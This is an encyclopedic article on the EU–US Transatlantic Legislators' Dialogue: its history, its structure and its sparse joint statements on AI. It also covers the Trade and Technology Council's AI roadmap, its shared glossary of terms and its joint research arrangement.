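# The Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue and EU–US parliamentary talks on AI

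## How the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue works

The Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD) is the standing exchange between the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected institution, and the US House of Representatives. Delegations meet, in principle twice a year, to discuss trade, security, technology and legislation on either side that might cause problems for the other. The meetings usually end with a joint statement. Only a few members of each body attend, out of 720 in the Parliament (MEPs), who come from 27 countries, and 435 in the House.

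### From trade visits to a formal dialogue

In 1972 Sam Gibbons, a member of the House committee that handles taxes and trade, led a group of colleagues to Brussels to meet the European Parliament, which then had little power. They were concerned about farm subsidies, steel tariffs and dumping. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *The U.S. Congress and the European Parliament*, House members and MEPs were soon meeting twice a year, once on each side of the Atlantic. By the mid-1980s the House Foreign Affairs Committee had taken over the arrangements, and discussions had turned to the Cold War and European integration.

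In 1995 the US government and the EU launched the New Transatlantic Agenda, a framework meant to move them from consulting each other to acting together. Their leaders declared that they "attached great importance to enhanced parliamentary links" but didn't specify what form those links should take, and little came of the commitment for more than three years. In January 1999, at their 50th meeting, the two delegations agreed to formalise their exchange and rename it the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue (TLD). Their joint statement presented the TLD as the formal response of the Parliament and "the U.S. Congress" to the 1995 commitment, although the American delegation came from the House alone. Congress wrote the new name into law that November.

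*Promoting transatlantic legislators dialogue*, a summary of the plan kept by the Union of International Associations (UIA), lists the forms of contact the two sides promised each other: teleconferences twice a year, liaison persons in the committees, a website, and regular meetings with the senior officials who prepared EU–US summits. Legislators first met those officials under the new scheme on 6 May 1999. They gave particular attention to "early warning", under which each side would alert the other to future laws or regulations likely to cause friction. Early warning is the part of the plan most relevant to AI, because it was meant for laws that one side drafts at home but that also bind companies on the other.

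The two chambers kept these promises unevenly. By 2013 every committee of the Parliament had named a staff contact for the TLD, but no standing committee of the House had. Fourteen years after the promises were made, the delegations were still calling for an early-warning system in their post-meeting press releases. In 2007 EU and US leaders made the TLD an adviser to the Transatlantic Economic Council, a new body for reducing trade barriers. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that anyone had told the TLD's chairs beforehand.

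### Two unequal delegations

The Parliament's side is permanent. At the start of each five-year term the Parliament sets up its delegations to foreign legislatures, of which there are now 48 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The European Parliament and U.S. Interests* (2026), and the political groups share out the seats roughly in proportion to their size. The delegation for relations with the United States, D-US for short, had 61 members in 2013 and was the oldest and largest of them. A steering committee coordinates its TLD work. In 2013 that committee consisted of the delegation's chair and two vice-chairs, plus ten MEPs who each chaired a standing committee, so that trade, environment and the rest all had a voice. Five permanent officials supported them, and in 2010 the Parliament had also opened a liaison office in Washington. The current chair is Brando Benifei, an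 Italian Social Democrat who was one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act. (A rapporteur is the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position on a bill and leads its negotiation.)

The House delegation, by contrast, has usually been a bipartisan group formed ad hoc to suit the agenda, according to the European Parliament's *A bridge between two houses*. It forms around a co-chair and a ranking member, the senior figure from the minority party. The present co-chair is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In 2013 the Speaker appointed the chair, and the Minority Leader and the Foreign Affairs Committee's ranking member appointed the vice-chair. Nobody formally nominated the other delegates, who had no fixed term, and attendance depended largely on whether the chair could persuade colleagues to come.

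A note in the U.S. Code title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* authorises $100,000 a year for the TLD's expenses but does not specify who should belong to it. The same title sets up the British-American Interparliamentary Group with up to 24 members of Congress, half of them senators, and specifies who appoints them.

The difference has practical effects. In 2011 the European side formed working groups on financial services and transport security and wrote a discussion paper for each. The Americans replied to the papers the following June but had still not named any members to the groups. Staffing is another problem, because the people who run the American side work for the Foreign Affairs Committee, which has no jurisdiction over most of the economic and regulatory matters on the agenda. House bills on AI, for example, go mostly to other committees, such as Energy and Commerce.

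Jim Costa, a California Democrat and long-time TLD leader, has tried to fix this by statute. His *Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue Act* (2022) followed the British-American model. It provided for a delegation of up to 24 members, half from each chamber, that would meet the Parliament at least twice a year. Costa argued in his office's statement, *Costa Introduces Bill to Make Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue the Official Group* (2022), that a formal delegation would give the United States a stronger foundation for advancing its interests abroad. The House sent the bill to the Foreign Affairs Committee the day he introduced it, and ProPublica's *H.R.6624* (2022) lists no later action. A similar bill had died in the same committee after 2019, according to LegiScan's *US HB4105* (2019). The Parliament still says efforts to upgrade the American side are under way.

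The Senate therefore remains outside the TLD, though visiting MEPs do meet senators separately. The European Parliament has at times wanted far more than a fixed delegation. One of its resolutions called for turning the TLD into a transatlantic assembly, with legislators' summits before the EU–US summits, but the idea found no support in Congress.

### From agenda to joint statement

Officials handle preparation on the European side. The contacts in each committee suggest topics, the steering committee decides who should go, and the Parliament's research staff write background papers. On the American side, the co-chair does much of this work, though the Speaker has sometimes set priorities, as in 2011.

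The European Parliament's *Report on the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue* (2005) describes one such meeting, held in Washington. In three sessions, the delegations took turns stating their views on Iraq, Iran, the arms embargo on China, UN reform and the Airbus–Boeing dispute. The fourth session dealt only with privacy and data protection, and the delegations brought in the US government's chief privacy officer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, a privacy campaigner and a representative of a data company. Three rapporteurs from the Parliament's civil liberties committee had special permission to join. Both delegations liked this format, and it best suits a technical subject such as AI because the participants included people who were handling legislation.

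The two chairmen then agreed a statement. Recent statements open in the name of all who took part. The one from Fort Worth in November 2024, which the Belgian MEP Sophie Wilmès published as *89th Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue* (2024), begins "We, the members of the European Parliament and the U.S. House of Representatives". During the pandemic the delegations talked online and still issued the Dialogue's *Joint Statement* (2020). The co-chairs have also issued a statement without the other members. In February 2022 they called for sanctions on Russia in a text that the Office of Rep. Jim Costa released as *Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue Co-Chairs Costa, Sikorski Issue Statement following the Russian invasion* (2022).

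None of these statements has legal force. A delegation cannot commit its chamber to hold a vote or pass a law, and there is no penalty for ignoring a statement. A statement matters only if the delegates who agreed to it take it back to the colleagues who write laws.

Few legislators attend the meetings. The European Parliament counted eleven MEPs and seven House members at the 90th, held in Warsaw in June 2025. The 91st took place in Nicosia a year later, and *ECR MEPs Kanko and Mularczyk*, a press release from the ECR Group, a conservative group of MEPs, confirms that it also produced a joint statement. Meetings have been less frequent than planned, with 41 between January 1999 and June 2026, or about three every two years. Continuity on the American side depends on a few individuals. Costa, vice-chair in 2013, was among the four House members whom the Cyprus Mail named in *Christodoulides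 meets US lawmakers to discuss strategic ties and regional developments* (2026).

### What the two legislatures can do

Members of Congress can introduce bills, but in the EU normally only the European Commission, the executive, can propose a law. The Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, can then amend, adopt or reject the proposal, and both must approve the text. MEPs can ask the Commission for a bill, but the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2013 that the Commission could take up to six months to answer and another year or more to draft it. Once a proposal exists, the rapporteur has substantial control over what happens to it in committee.

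Any member of Congress, by contrast, can introduce a bill on any day the chamber allows it. Passing it is harder, as Costa's bills show, because it needs the approval of both the House and the Senate and normally the president's signature. So a House member at a TLD meeting can offer to introduce a bill but can promise little about whether it will become law, while an MEP may be working on a proposal that will probably become law in some form but that the MEP could not have introduced.

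The Parliament also has more power than Congress over foreign agreements, which have needed its approval since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected an agreement that gave US authorities access to European financial data for tracking terrorists, then accepted a revised one in July after winning stronger privacy protections. Congress did not vote on either version, because the US government had negotiated them as executive agreements within existing law.

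Supporters of closer ties argue that earlier talks might have softened laws that surprised the other side or were poorly received there, such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on company accounts and the EU's REACH rules on chemicals. Sceptics reply that the two legislative calendars rarely line up. That is a fair objection to passing parallel laws, but legislators can give advance notice even when the other chamber has no bill of its own, as long as they talk while the text can still be changed.

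### What each side brings to a talk on AI

The European legislators come to talks on AI with a statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices, may go on sale only if their makers manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act sets lighter disclosure requirements for chatbots and synthetic media, and no requirements for most other software.

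Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, have separate duties. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

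The AI Act deliberately applies beyond the EU. It covers any developer that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and some whose systems run elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. Most of the leading general-purpose models are American, so when MEPs discuss the Act with visiting members of Congress, they are in effect discussing the regulation of companies those members represent.

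The AI Act's timetable has changed. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by demanding documents, ordering recalls and imposing fines, started a year later, as the Future of Life Institute set out in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. High-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due on the same date, 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed some of its duties. The new high-risk dates are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Parliament and Council both backed these dates well before they settled the rest of the law. Their talks stalled in April over how far product-safety law should replace the AI Act for regulated products, as Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall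 as key compliance deadline looms*.

As of late 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law for the American members to defend. President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist, but an order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so a lasting override would need Congress. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate, which does not take part in the TLD, removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

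The states have meanwhile kept legislating, especially on the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the two best-known laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028.

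These laws are much narrower than the AI Act and do not cover hiring software or medical devices. They most resemble the Act's duties for systemic-risk models. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) summarises remarks by Joseph Dunne of George Washington University, who sees the two sides as closer than their reputations suggest. In his account, both started out wanting trustworthy, safe and competitive AI, and then Europe legislated for rights while the United States relied on softer tools, the market and the courts.

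This leaves an awkward gap for the TLD, because the Americans who have written the rules most comparable to the EU's are state legislators, not members of the House. Some of them have gone to Europe on their own. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of state lawmakers visited Paris and Brussels and met MEPs and Commission staff. In its account of the trip, which the Future of Life Institute summarised, the German Marshall Fund identified children's safety and red lines for high-risk AI as the areas where early agreement was most likely.

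## What the Dialogue's meetings have said about AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Parliament and the Council agreed on its content in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The "early warning" promised in 1999 had its best chance of working for AI before the December deal, while the text could still change. House members could have explained what the bill would do to American companies, and MEPs could have explained which parts they meant to keep. The delegations met during that time, but their fullest known statement on AI dates from November 2024, after the law was finished.

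### While Europe wrote its law

In August 2020, the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue urged both sides to hold each other accountable "on technology issues, in terms of market and ethics" and to coordinate export controls, mostly with China in mind. The joint statement did not mention AI.

Five MEPs, including the chairs of the Parliament's foreign affairs and trade committees, went to Washington for a meeting on 20 and 21 July 2021, three months after the Commission published its proposal. In *Co-Chairs Costa, Sikorski Issue Statement following Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue meeting in Washington* (Office of Congressman Jim Costa, 2021), the co-chairs supported "joint actions to set standards in the technology space" that would reflect shared values. They also asked for "a significant parliamentary dimension" in the new Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum of EU commissioners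 and US cabinet members. The statement again did not mention AI, or the bill that the Parliament was about to start amending. When the TTC first met that September, the co-chairs welcomed it in another statement (Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue, 2021).

The delegations planned to continue their talks in Slovenia that autumn and in Paris in May 2022, but it is unclear whether either meeting took place. They met in Washington again in December 2022 for the 85th inter-parliamentary meeting. *Costa hosts 85th EU-U.S. Inter-Parliamentary meeting of TLD* (2022), from the Office of Congressman Jim Costa, lists the meeting's main themes as inflation, energy security and human rights.

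The Stockholm meeting on 16 and 17 June 2023 was the best timed for discussing the AI Act. Two days earlier, the Parliament had adopted its negotiating position on the act, with new duties for the models behind products like ChatGPT, and talks with the national governments were just beginning. The European Parliament's *86th EU-US Inter-Parliamentary Meeting, 16-17 June 2023, Stockholm, Sweden* (2023) lists Commission and NATO officials and think-tank experts among the participants. Ten members of Congress attended, according to Samoa News' *Amata takes part in Transatlantic Legislators Dialogue in Sweden*, as did eight MEPs. Uifa'atali Amata, the delegate for American Samoa, singled out the discussions of the Indo-Pacific, trade and Ukraine, but one participant's selection doesn't show whether AI came up.

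By October 2023, the European side wanted the TTC to "produce tangible results" on disinformation and on reducing the risks of AI development (McAllister and Sikorski, 2023, *Statement on the US-EU Summit of 20 October 2023*). McAllister and Sikorski expected to discuss the summit's results with members of Congress at the 87th meeting in early December. The delegations would then have met at almost the same time as the Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the AI Act, but it is uncertain whether the meeting took place as scheduled.

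The delegations met in April 2024, probably in Brussels, since Belgium then held the presidency of the Council of the EU. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, hosted a dinner on trade and security for the participants on 3 April (AmCham EU, 2024). The Parliament had passed the AI Act by then.

A search found none of the official joint statements from the Stockholm, April 2024, Warsaw and Nicosia meetings, so it is unclear what, if anything, the delegations agreed on AI at those four meetings.

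### The Fort Worth statement

The delegations met for the 89th time in Fort Worth, Texas, on 8 and 9 November 2024, days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The full text of their long joint statement is available, and all its language on AI is in one paragraph. That paragraph opens with the aims of resilient supply chains, protected infrastructure and coordinated export controls, which the delegates carried over from April. The sentences on AI come next and don't mention April, so they may have been new.

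First, the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue committed itself to "human-centric development and deployment of artificial intelligence" that preserves human rights and democratic values. "Human-centric" is a European term that the AI Act's first article uses to describe the law's purpose. House members from both parties thus accepted the EU's vocabulary without accepting the Act itself, which had been in force for three months and does not appear in the statement. The commitment has no deadline and assigns no tasks.

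The passage on cyberattacks is more urgent. The delegates warned that hostile actors could use AI to "supercharge" their attacks, so "we must invest heavily in cybersecurity" and use AI to detect attacks and respond faster. They didn't propose a sum, a budget line or an agency to spend the money, even though Congress votes on federal spending and the Parliament shares control of the EU budget with the national governments.

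The delegates promised to address staff shortages in cybersecurity and called for a new generation of cybersecurity and AI experts. They wanted vocational schools and "non-traditional forms of learning" to take part alongside universities. This is the most practical of the AI passages because it identifies the kinds of institution that should provide the training. But it doesn't include a programme, a target number or a date, and schooling is mainly the responsibility of EU member states and US states, which did not take part in the meeting.

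The fourth passage calls for stronger digital cooperation, "also in the framework of the Trade and Technology Council". The delegates did name a body here, but they gave it no specific task, and the Council's American members were about to leave office with President Biden.

The statement's paragraph on AI does not require legislators to introduce a bill or change a vote. The statement is more specific on other subjects, giving the size of the loans to Ukraine, up to €35 billion from the EU and $20 billion from the United States, and citing a UN resolution on Lebanon by number. But in both cases the delegates were endorsing decisions that governments or the UN had already made. On AI, the two sides had no common decision to endorse and did not try to draft one.

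### Under the second Trump administration

Without the statements from Warsaw and Nicosia, it is impossible to tell whether the delegations kept the Fort Worth language after Trump returned to office. Other records give some idea of the circumstances the delegates faced.

Before the first of these meetings, Brando Benifei led five MEPs to Washington in April 2025, shortly after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. They planned to meet the House committee on competition with China, the new leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee, State Department officials and the US Chamber of Commerce. The European Parliament's *MEPs travel to Washington DC to discuss transatlantic relations with US counterparts* lists the expected topics as Ukraine, trade, NATO cooperation, China and the future of transatlantic ties. AI is not among them, although Benifei had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament.

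The 90th meeting followed in Warsaw on 14 and 15 June 2025. The first working session was about trade and investment, according to AmCham EU's *Stressing why strong transatlantic ties matter in Warsaw* (2025), and a representative of GE HealthCare spoke alongside the EU's ambassador to Washington. The legislators also had good reasons to discuss AI. The House had voted three weeks earlier for its ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had not yet removed, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect seven weeks later.

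In March 2026 Benifei returned to Washington for two days with the foreign affairs committee's standing rapporteur on EU–US relations. They met Nathaniel Moran, the American co-chair, and their programme included meetings with the US Trade Representative and business leaders and a visit to the Supreme Court. The European Parliament's *Delegation visit to Washington D.C. to meet Congress Members and stakeholders* (2026) lists Ukraine, the Middle East, trade and critical raw materials "among others". AI may have been one of the other issues, but the delegation did not list it as a main one.

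The MEPs discussed AI with the US executive on 28 January 2026, when they questioned Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU. The European Parliament listed "AI and EU digital regulation" first among the issues raised.

The 91st meeting took place in Nicosia on 19 and 20 June 2026. In a press release from the ECR Group, two conservative MEPs welcomed the joint statement's passages on foreign interference, the Middle East, economic security and raw materials. The press release does not mention AI, but the joint statement may still mention it, since parties use press releases to highlight their own priorities.

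### How regular the meetings are

The TLD's meetings are numbered, so readers can check how close it has come in recent years to its planned two a year.

| Meeting | Date and place | Known attendance | AI in the official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 session | 20–21 July 2021, Washington | 5 MEPs | Not mentioned; technology standards only |
| 85th | December 2022, Washington | Unknown | Text not found |
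| 86th | 16–17 June 2023, Stockholm | 10 from Congress, 8 MEPs | Text not found |
| 87th | Planned for December 2023, United States | Unknown | Text not found |
| 88th | Apparently April 2024, probably Brussels | Unknown | Text not found |
| 89th | 8–9 November 2024, Fort Worth | Unknown | One paragraph |
| 90th | 14–15 June 2025, Warsaw | 7 from Congress, 11 MEPs | Text not found |
| 91st | 19–20 June 2026, Nicosia | At least 4 from Congress | Text not found |

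BTA's *Sofia Hosts Inter-parliamentary Meeting of European Parliament and United States Congress* records that the 82nd meeting was in Sofia in June 2018. The 85th came four and a half years later, an average of one meeting every 18 months. The pandemic caused much of the delay. Only the 83rd and 84th meetings fell between those two, so the July 2021, Slovenian and Paris sessions cannot all have counted as full meetings.

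The delegations then met more often, holding five more meetings in the 30 months from December 2022 to June 2025, an average of two a year. The next meeting came a year later. Both meetings held during the second Trump administration up to June 2026 were in Europe, in the country that held the Council presidency, so the American side skipped its usual turn as host.

Three meetings are too few to establish the decline in American attendance that the table suggests. The figure for Nicosia may also be too low, because it counts only the members whom the Cyprus Mail named at the presidential palace, and others may have attended the meeting without going there.

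### The case for persisting

Six days before the midterm elections of November 2026, Armida van Rij and James Green argued in the Centre for European Reform's *How Europe can strengthen transatlantic relations through Congress and the US states* that Europe should invest more in Congress. They accepted that Congress has given up much of its influence over foreign policy to the president, but it still controls federal spending, can legislate on tax and trade, and directs Pentagon policy through the annual defence bill. They expected newcomers with few settled views on Europe to take nearly a fifth of House seats or more. Members also go on to become governors or join the executive, so contacts made now may matter more later. Van Rij and Green didn't expect results in the remaining two years of Trump's term.

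In March 2024, Nicholas Lokker and Jason Moyer wrote in The Hill's *It's time for Congress to commit to better US-EU relations* that the TLD had produced little beyond "perfunctory joint statements". Lokker had worked in the Parliament's liaison office in Washington. They blamed a lack of commitment in Congress, saying that the ad hoc American delegation comes together too late to agree on legislative priorities and that its members kept leaving sessions in Washington to vote.

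As a remedy, Lokker and Moyer proposed putting the same people in charge of the TLD and the House's EU Caucus, a group of members interested in Europe, and using the caucus to prepare meetings and supply delegates. They also wanted senators to join. A more ambitious proposal was to copy the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which has permanent staff and its own funding, and whose work they say often influences legislation. The delegations have since tried one of the smaller suggestions, a meeting outside Washington. Lokker and Moyer had doubted that a change of location would be enough, and on AI the Fort Worth text supports their doubt.

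These two positions are compatible. Van Rij and Green defend relationships with Congress in general, and Lokker and Moyer also want such relationships but think the TLD is bad at building them. High turnover strengthens both arguments, since it brings in new members to win over and removes ones MEPs already know. A delegation newly assembled for each meeting does little to replace those contacts.

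Joint statements also don't capture all of the TLD's value. In *Association Speaks at Special Event with the EU*, the California cotton growers' association CCGGA describes telling TLD members, including Moran and Benifei, about its concerns over pesticide limits and new EU packaging rules. This is the kind of early warning the founders intended, with the affected industry and legislators from both sides in the same room. A similar session on the AI Act in 2022 or 2023 could have been useful, but there is no sign in the known record that the TLD held one. So far, the TLD has been a way for legislators to keep in touch on AI. Any influence it has had on AI legislation must have come through private conversations.

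### What the Parliament could bring next

MEPs have since become more ambitious about international rules. When the Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, speakers from several groups wanted to work with both the United States and China. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty", modelled on arms control, that would turn the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process into binding rules. Axel Voss, a German conservative, preferred an inspection regime like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, with compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale and a duty to report incidents. Earlier that month the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

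Not everyone wanted to start with new restrictions. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had steered the AI Omnibus through the Parliament with Michael McNamara, told the Greens and Socialists that they lived on a "different planet". In her view, Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the rules. McNamara stressed that the EU needs to talk to governments it disagrees with, which at times include the US government.

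A treaty is probably the worst subject to take to the TLD. In the United States the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them, so the House members in the TLD could do little more than encourage one. Incident reporting looks more promising. The AI Act and California law already require it for the most powerful models, New York will from January, and any House member could introduce a federal bill on it. Benifei has recently focused on compensation. He argues that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without paying its victims anything, and that the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law left people struggling to prove fault. American legislators would have relevant experience to share, because their system relies heavily on lawsuits.

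Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *A Blue Wave in America*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts their Senate total at 54 seats or more. As of January 2026, the European Parliament listed Moran as co-chair and Jim Costa as ranking member. If the new Speaker follows past practice, a Democrat will become co-chair in January 2027 and a Republican will become ranking member. Costa, who was co-chair when Democrats last controlled the House, would be the natural choice for co-chair if he is in the new Congress.

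In a statement the day after the vote, Benifei called the result "a clear signal against Trump's agenda" and said Europe was ready to relaunch dialogue with the new Congress, according to the European Parliament's summary. His delegation met on 9 November to discuss what the elections meant for Europe. His partisan tone is a risk in a bipartisan forum. President Trump could also still veto any AI bill that came out of the next meeting.

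## The Trade and Technology Council's agreements on AI

The EU and US executive branches negotiated on AI separately from the legislators, through the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). Its ministers met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, and no seventh meeting is known to have taken place. They agreed on a glossary, a plan for technical work and a research partnership, none of which was binding.

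### A forum for ministers

Europeans proposed the TTC to the first Trump administration, which ignored the invitation, according to the think tank CEPA. They wanted a way to keep talking without the high stakes of a free trade deal. President Biden's team accepted. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy* credits Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, with laying the groundwork. EU and US leaders launched the TTC at their Brussels summit in June 2021.

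The same five people co-chaired the Council's first meeting, in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021, and its last. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai represented the United States. Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, both executive vice-presidents of the Commission, represented the EU.

Ten working groups, led by US agencies and Commission departments, prepared the ministers' decisions. In Pittsburgh the ministers gave each group a list of tasks and asked for progress by the next meeting. They assigned AI to the group on technology standards, which did most of the later work on it. The group on the misuse of technology was to look at social scoring and help develop trustworthy AI.

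Legislators had no formal role in these agreements. In USTR's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the ministers promised to consult businesses, unions, non-profits and academics, but gave no role to Congress or the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows, however, that the Commission sent the EU's national governments the draft statement and AI plan for endorsement before the December 2022 meeting. The co-chairs of the Transatlantic Legislators' Dialogue had asked for a parliamentary dimension, but the ministers did not create one.

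### What changed before Pittsburgh

Two weeks before the first meeting, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent national officials a draft statement on AI, *points for an EU-US statement on AI* (2021). The ministers adopted a longer text that committed them to less.

| Subject | Draft of 15 September | Text adopted on 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Seven common principles that apply in both jurisdictions | An effort to develop "a mutual understanding" of the principles |
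| Tools to measure trustworthiness | Both sides "agree to discuss" them | Both sides "intend to discuss" them |
| Biometric identification | A common toolkit to measure and evaluate its use, including facial recognition | No mention |
| Social scoring | Opposition to systems that violate rights | The same, plus concern about its use by authoritarian governments |
| Joint projects | None | Work on trustworthy AI and privacy technology, and a study of AI's effect on jobs |

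The draft's seven principles, from human oversight to accountability, are the requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The draft has a blank for the steps taken by US agencies. It therefore shows what the European side hoped for, and it is unclear whether the Americans ever accepted the biometric toolkit.

The toolkit would have given both governments a common way to assess how police forces and others use facial recognition, then among the most disputed subjects in the AI Act, but it would not have banned anything. Neither version of the text gives the ministers' reason for dropping it, and their later plans for AI did not revive it. Csernatoni (2023), in *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*, observed that the TTC was concentrating on technical questions and standards rather than on prohibiting worrying uses such as facial recognition in public spaces.

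The study on jobs did appear, in December 2022. It was the first of the Pittsburgh promises on AI to end in a publication.

### The Joint Roadmap

On 5 December 2022, ministers at the third meeting of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council issued the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, a plan for shared AI terms, standards work and risk monitoring. It separates short-term from long-term aims but sets no dates for either. The Joint Roadmap concedes that the two sides "may have different views on regulatory approaches", including on who should be legally responsible for managing risk.

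That was the main disagreement over the AI Act. According to Csernatoni, the US administration had warned that risk-management duties for providers of general-purpose AI could prove "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The Roadmap covered matters that both a regulator and a voluntary scheme would need, such as definitions, measurements and incident data, and did not address the disagreement. Officials explained at the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) that the TTC would not write technical standards itself. That remained the job of standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

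The plan called for three expert groups: one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on monitoring risks. At their fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, the ministers announced that all three had started work.

The terminology group produced the most. Its first list had 65 terms, and the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* sets out European, American and joint definitions side by side. Some joint definitions adopt one side's wording. The definition of machine learning repeats the European one almost word for word, while the definition of an autonomous system comes from the US Defense Department. The experts said they were not aiming for "complete harmonisation", and they left out terms that legislators were still defining, so the first edition had no entry for "AI system", the term that determines what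 the AI Act covers.

A second edition followed in April 2024, a month after the Parliament passed the AI Act. The experts had received 34 contributions from outside, and they amended 24 terms and added 13, which makes 78 in all. Three definitions from the second edition give an idea of the work:

- An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce, for example a prediction, a piece of content or a decision, and whose output can affect the physical world or a virtual one.
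- *Data poisoning* is an attack in which someone alters training data in order to corrupt the model that learns from it.
- *Trustworthy AI* is lawful, ethical and robust. It is also, among other things, safe, secure, explainable, and fair "with harmful bias managed".

The third definition combines two lists, one from the EU's expert group and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agreement was easy because "lawful" means compliance with whichever laws apply locally. A hiring tool could meet the definition in Texas without the record-keeping and human oversight that the AI Act will require for the same tool in Germany.

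The glossary's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies to which the United States and most EU countries belong. The AI Act's definition is very similar. The experts took the definition of "deep fake" directly from the Act. So on these legally important terms the glossary followed rules that others had written, and there is little sign that it shaped them. It may still help engineers and standards writers, who otherwise have to check whether "bias" means the same thing in two documents.

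The other two groups produced much less. By May 2023, officials had mapped each side's role in international standards work to find standards of common interest. They had also planned a public online collection of methods for measuring whether AI is trustworthy, with agreed criteria for what to include. Neither the Luleå statement nor the one from the final meeting reports that the collection was ready.

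The risk group was to build a tracker of existing and emerging risks, including those that arise when several systems interact. The tracker would draw partly on records of AI incidents and the harm they caused, and the two sides hoped to use this evidence later to develop tests and forecasts. At Luleå the ministers promised a catalogue of risks, including those of generative AI, but they did not mention it at their last meeting, and no published version is known. A shared tracker would be useful now that the AI Act and California law both require developers to report serious incidents.

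### Joint research without shared data

On 27 January 2023, officials signed a separate research agreement at a ceremony held simultaneously in Washington and Brussels. The U.S. Department of State's *Under Secretary Fernandez Signs Administrative Arrangement with European Commission’s Directorate General* (2023) names Jose W. Fernandez as the American signatory. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, signed for the EU, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023).

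This Administrative Arrangement covers extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, electricity grids, and agriculture. The White House's *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) promised "a joint development model and integrated research". VOA reported that, according to a senior American official, the two sides would build joint models while "leaving data where it is", with American data staying in the United States and European data in Europe.

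Federated learning, one of the terms in the TTC's glossary, fits this description. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the parameters, which are the numbers the model has learned. The participants then combine these into one model, which each can train further. Two hospitals could use this technique to improve a diagnostic model without exchanging patient records.

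At their Luleå meeting, the EU and US planned to start with an internal catalogue of existing research. By April 2024, their working groups had defined milestones for extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction, but the ministers reported only "constructive progress" in health and agriculture.

Weather is the best-documented field. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) took part for Europe and says the partners chose two projects in early 2024. One, described in ECMWF's *Enhancing Tropical Cyclone Forecasting in the Caribbean*, aimed to give local forecasters earlier and more accurate warnings.

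ECMWF and Commission staff discussed the cyclone work with the US weather agency, NOAA, on 14 August 2024. They agreed to "share data and compare model outputs", according to the published meeting notes (ECMWF, 2024). Their tasks for the next meeting included creating accounts for a shared wiki and uploading their slides. This contact between specialists was useful, but comparing model outputs falls far short of building a model together, and the partners had signed the arrangement 19 months earlier. ECMWF did publish first results for Hurricane Beryl, using a European simulation.

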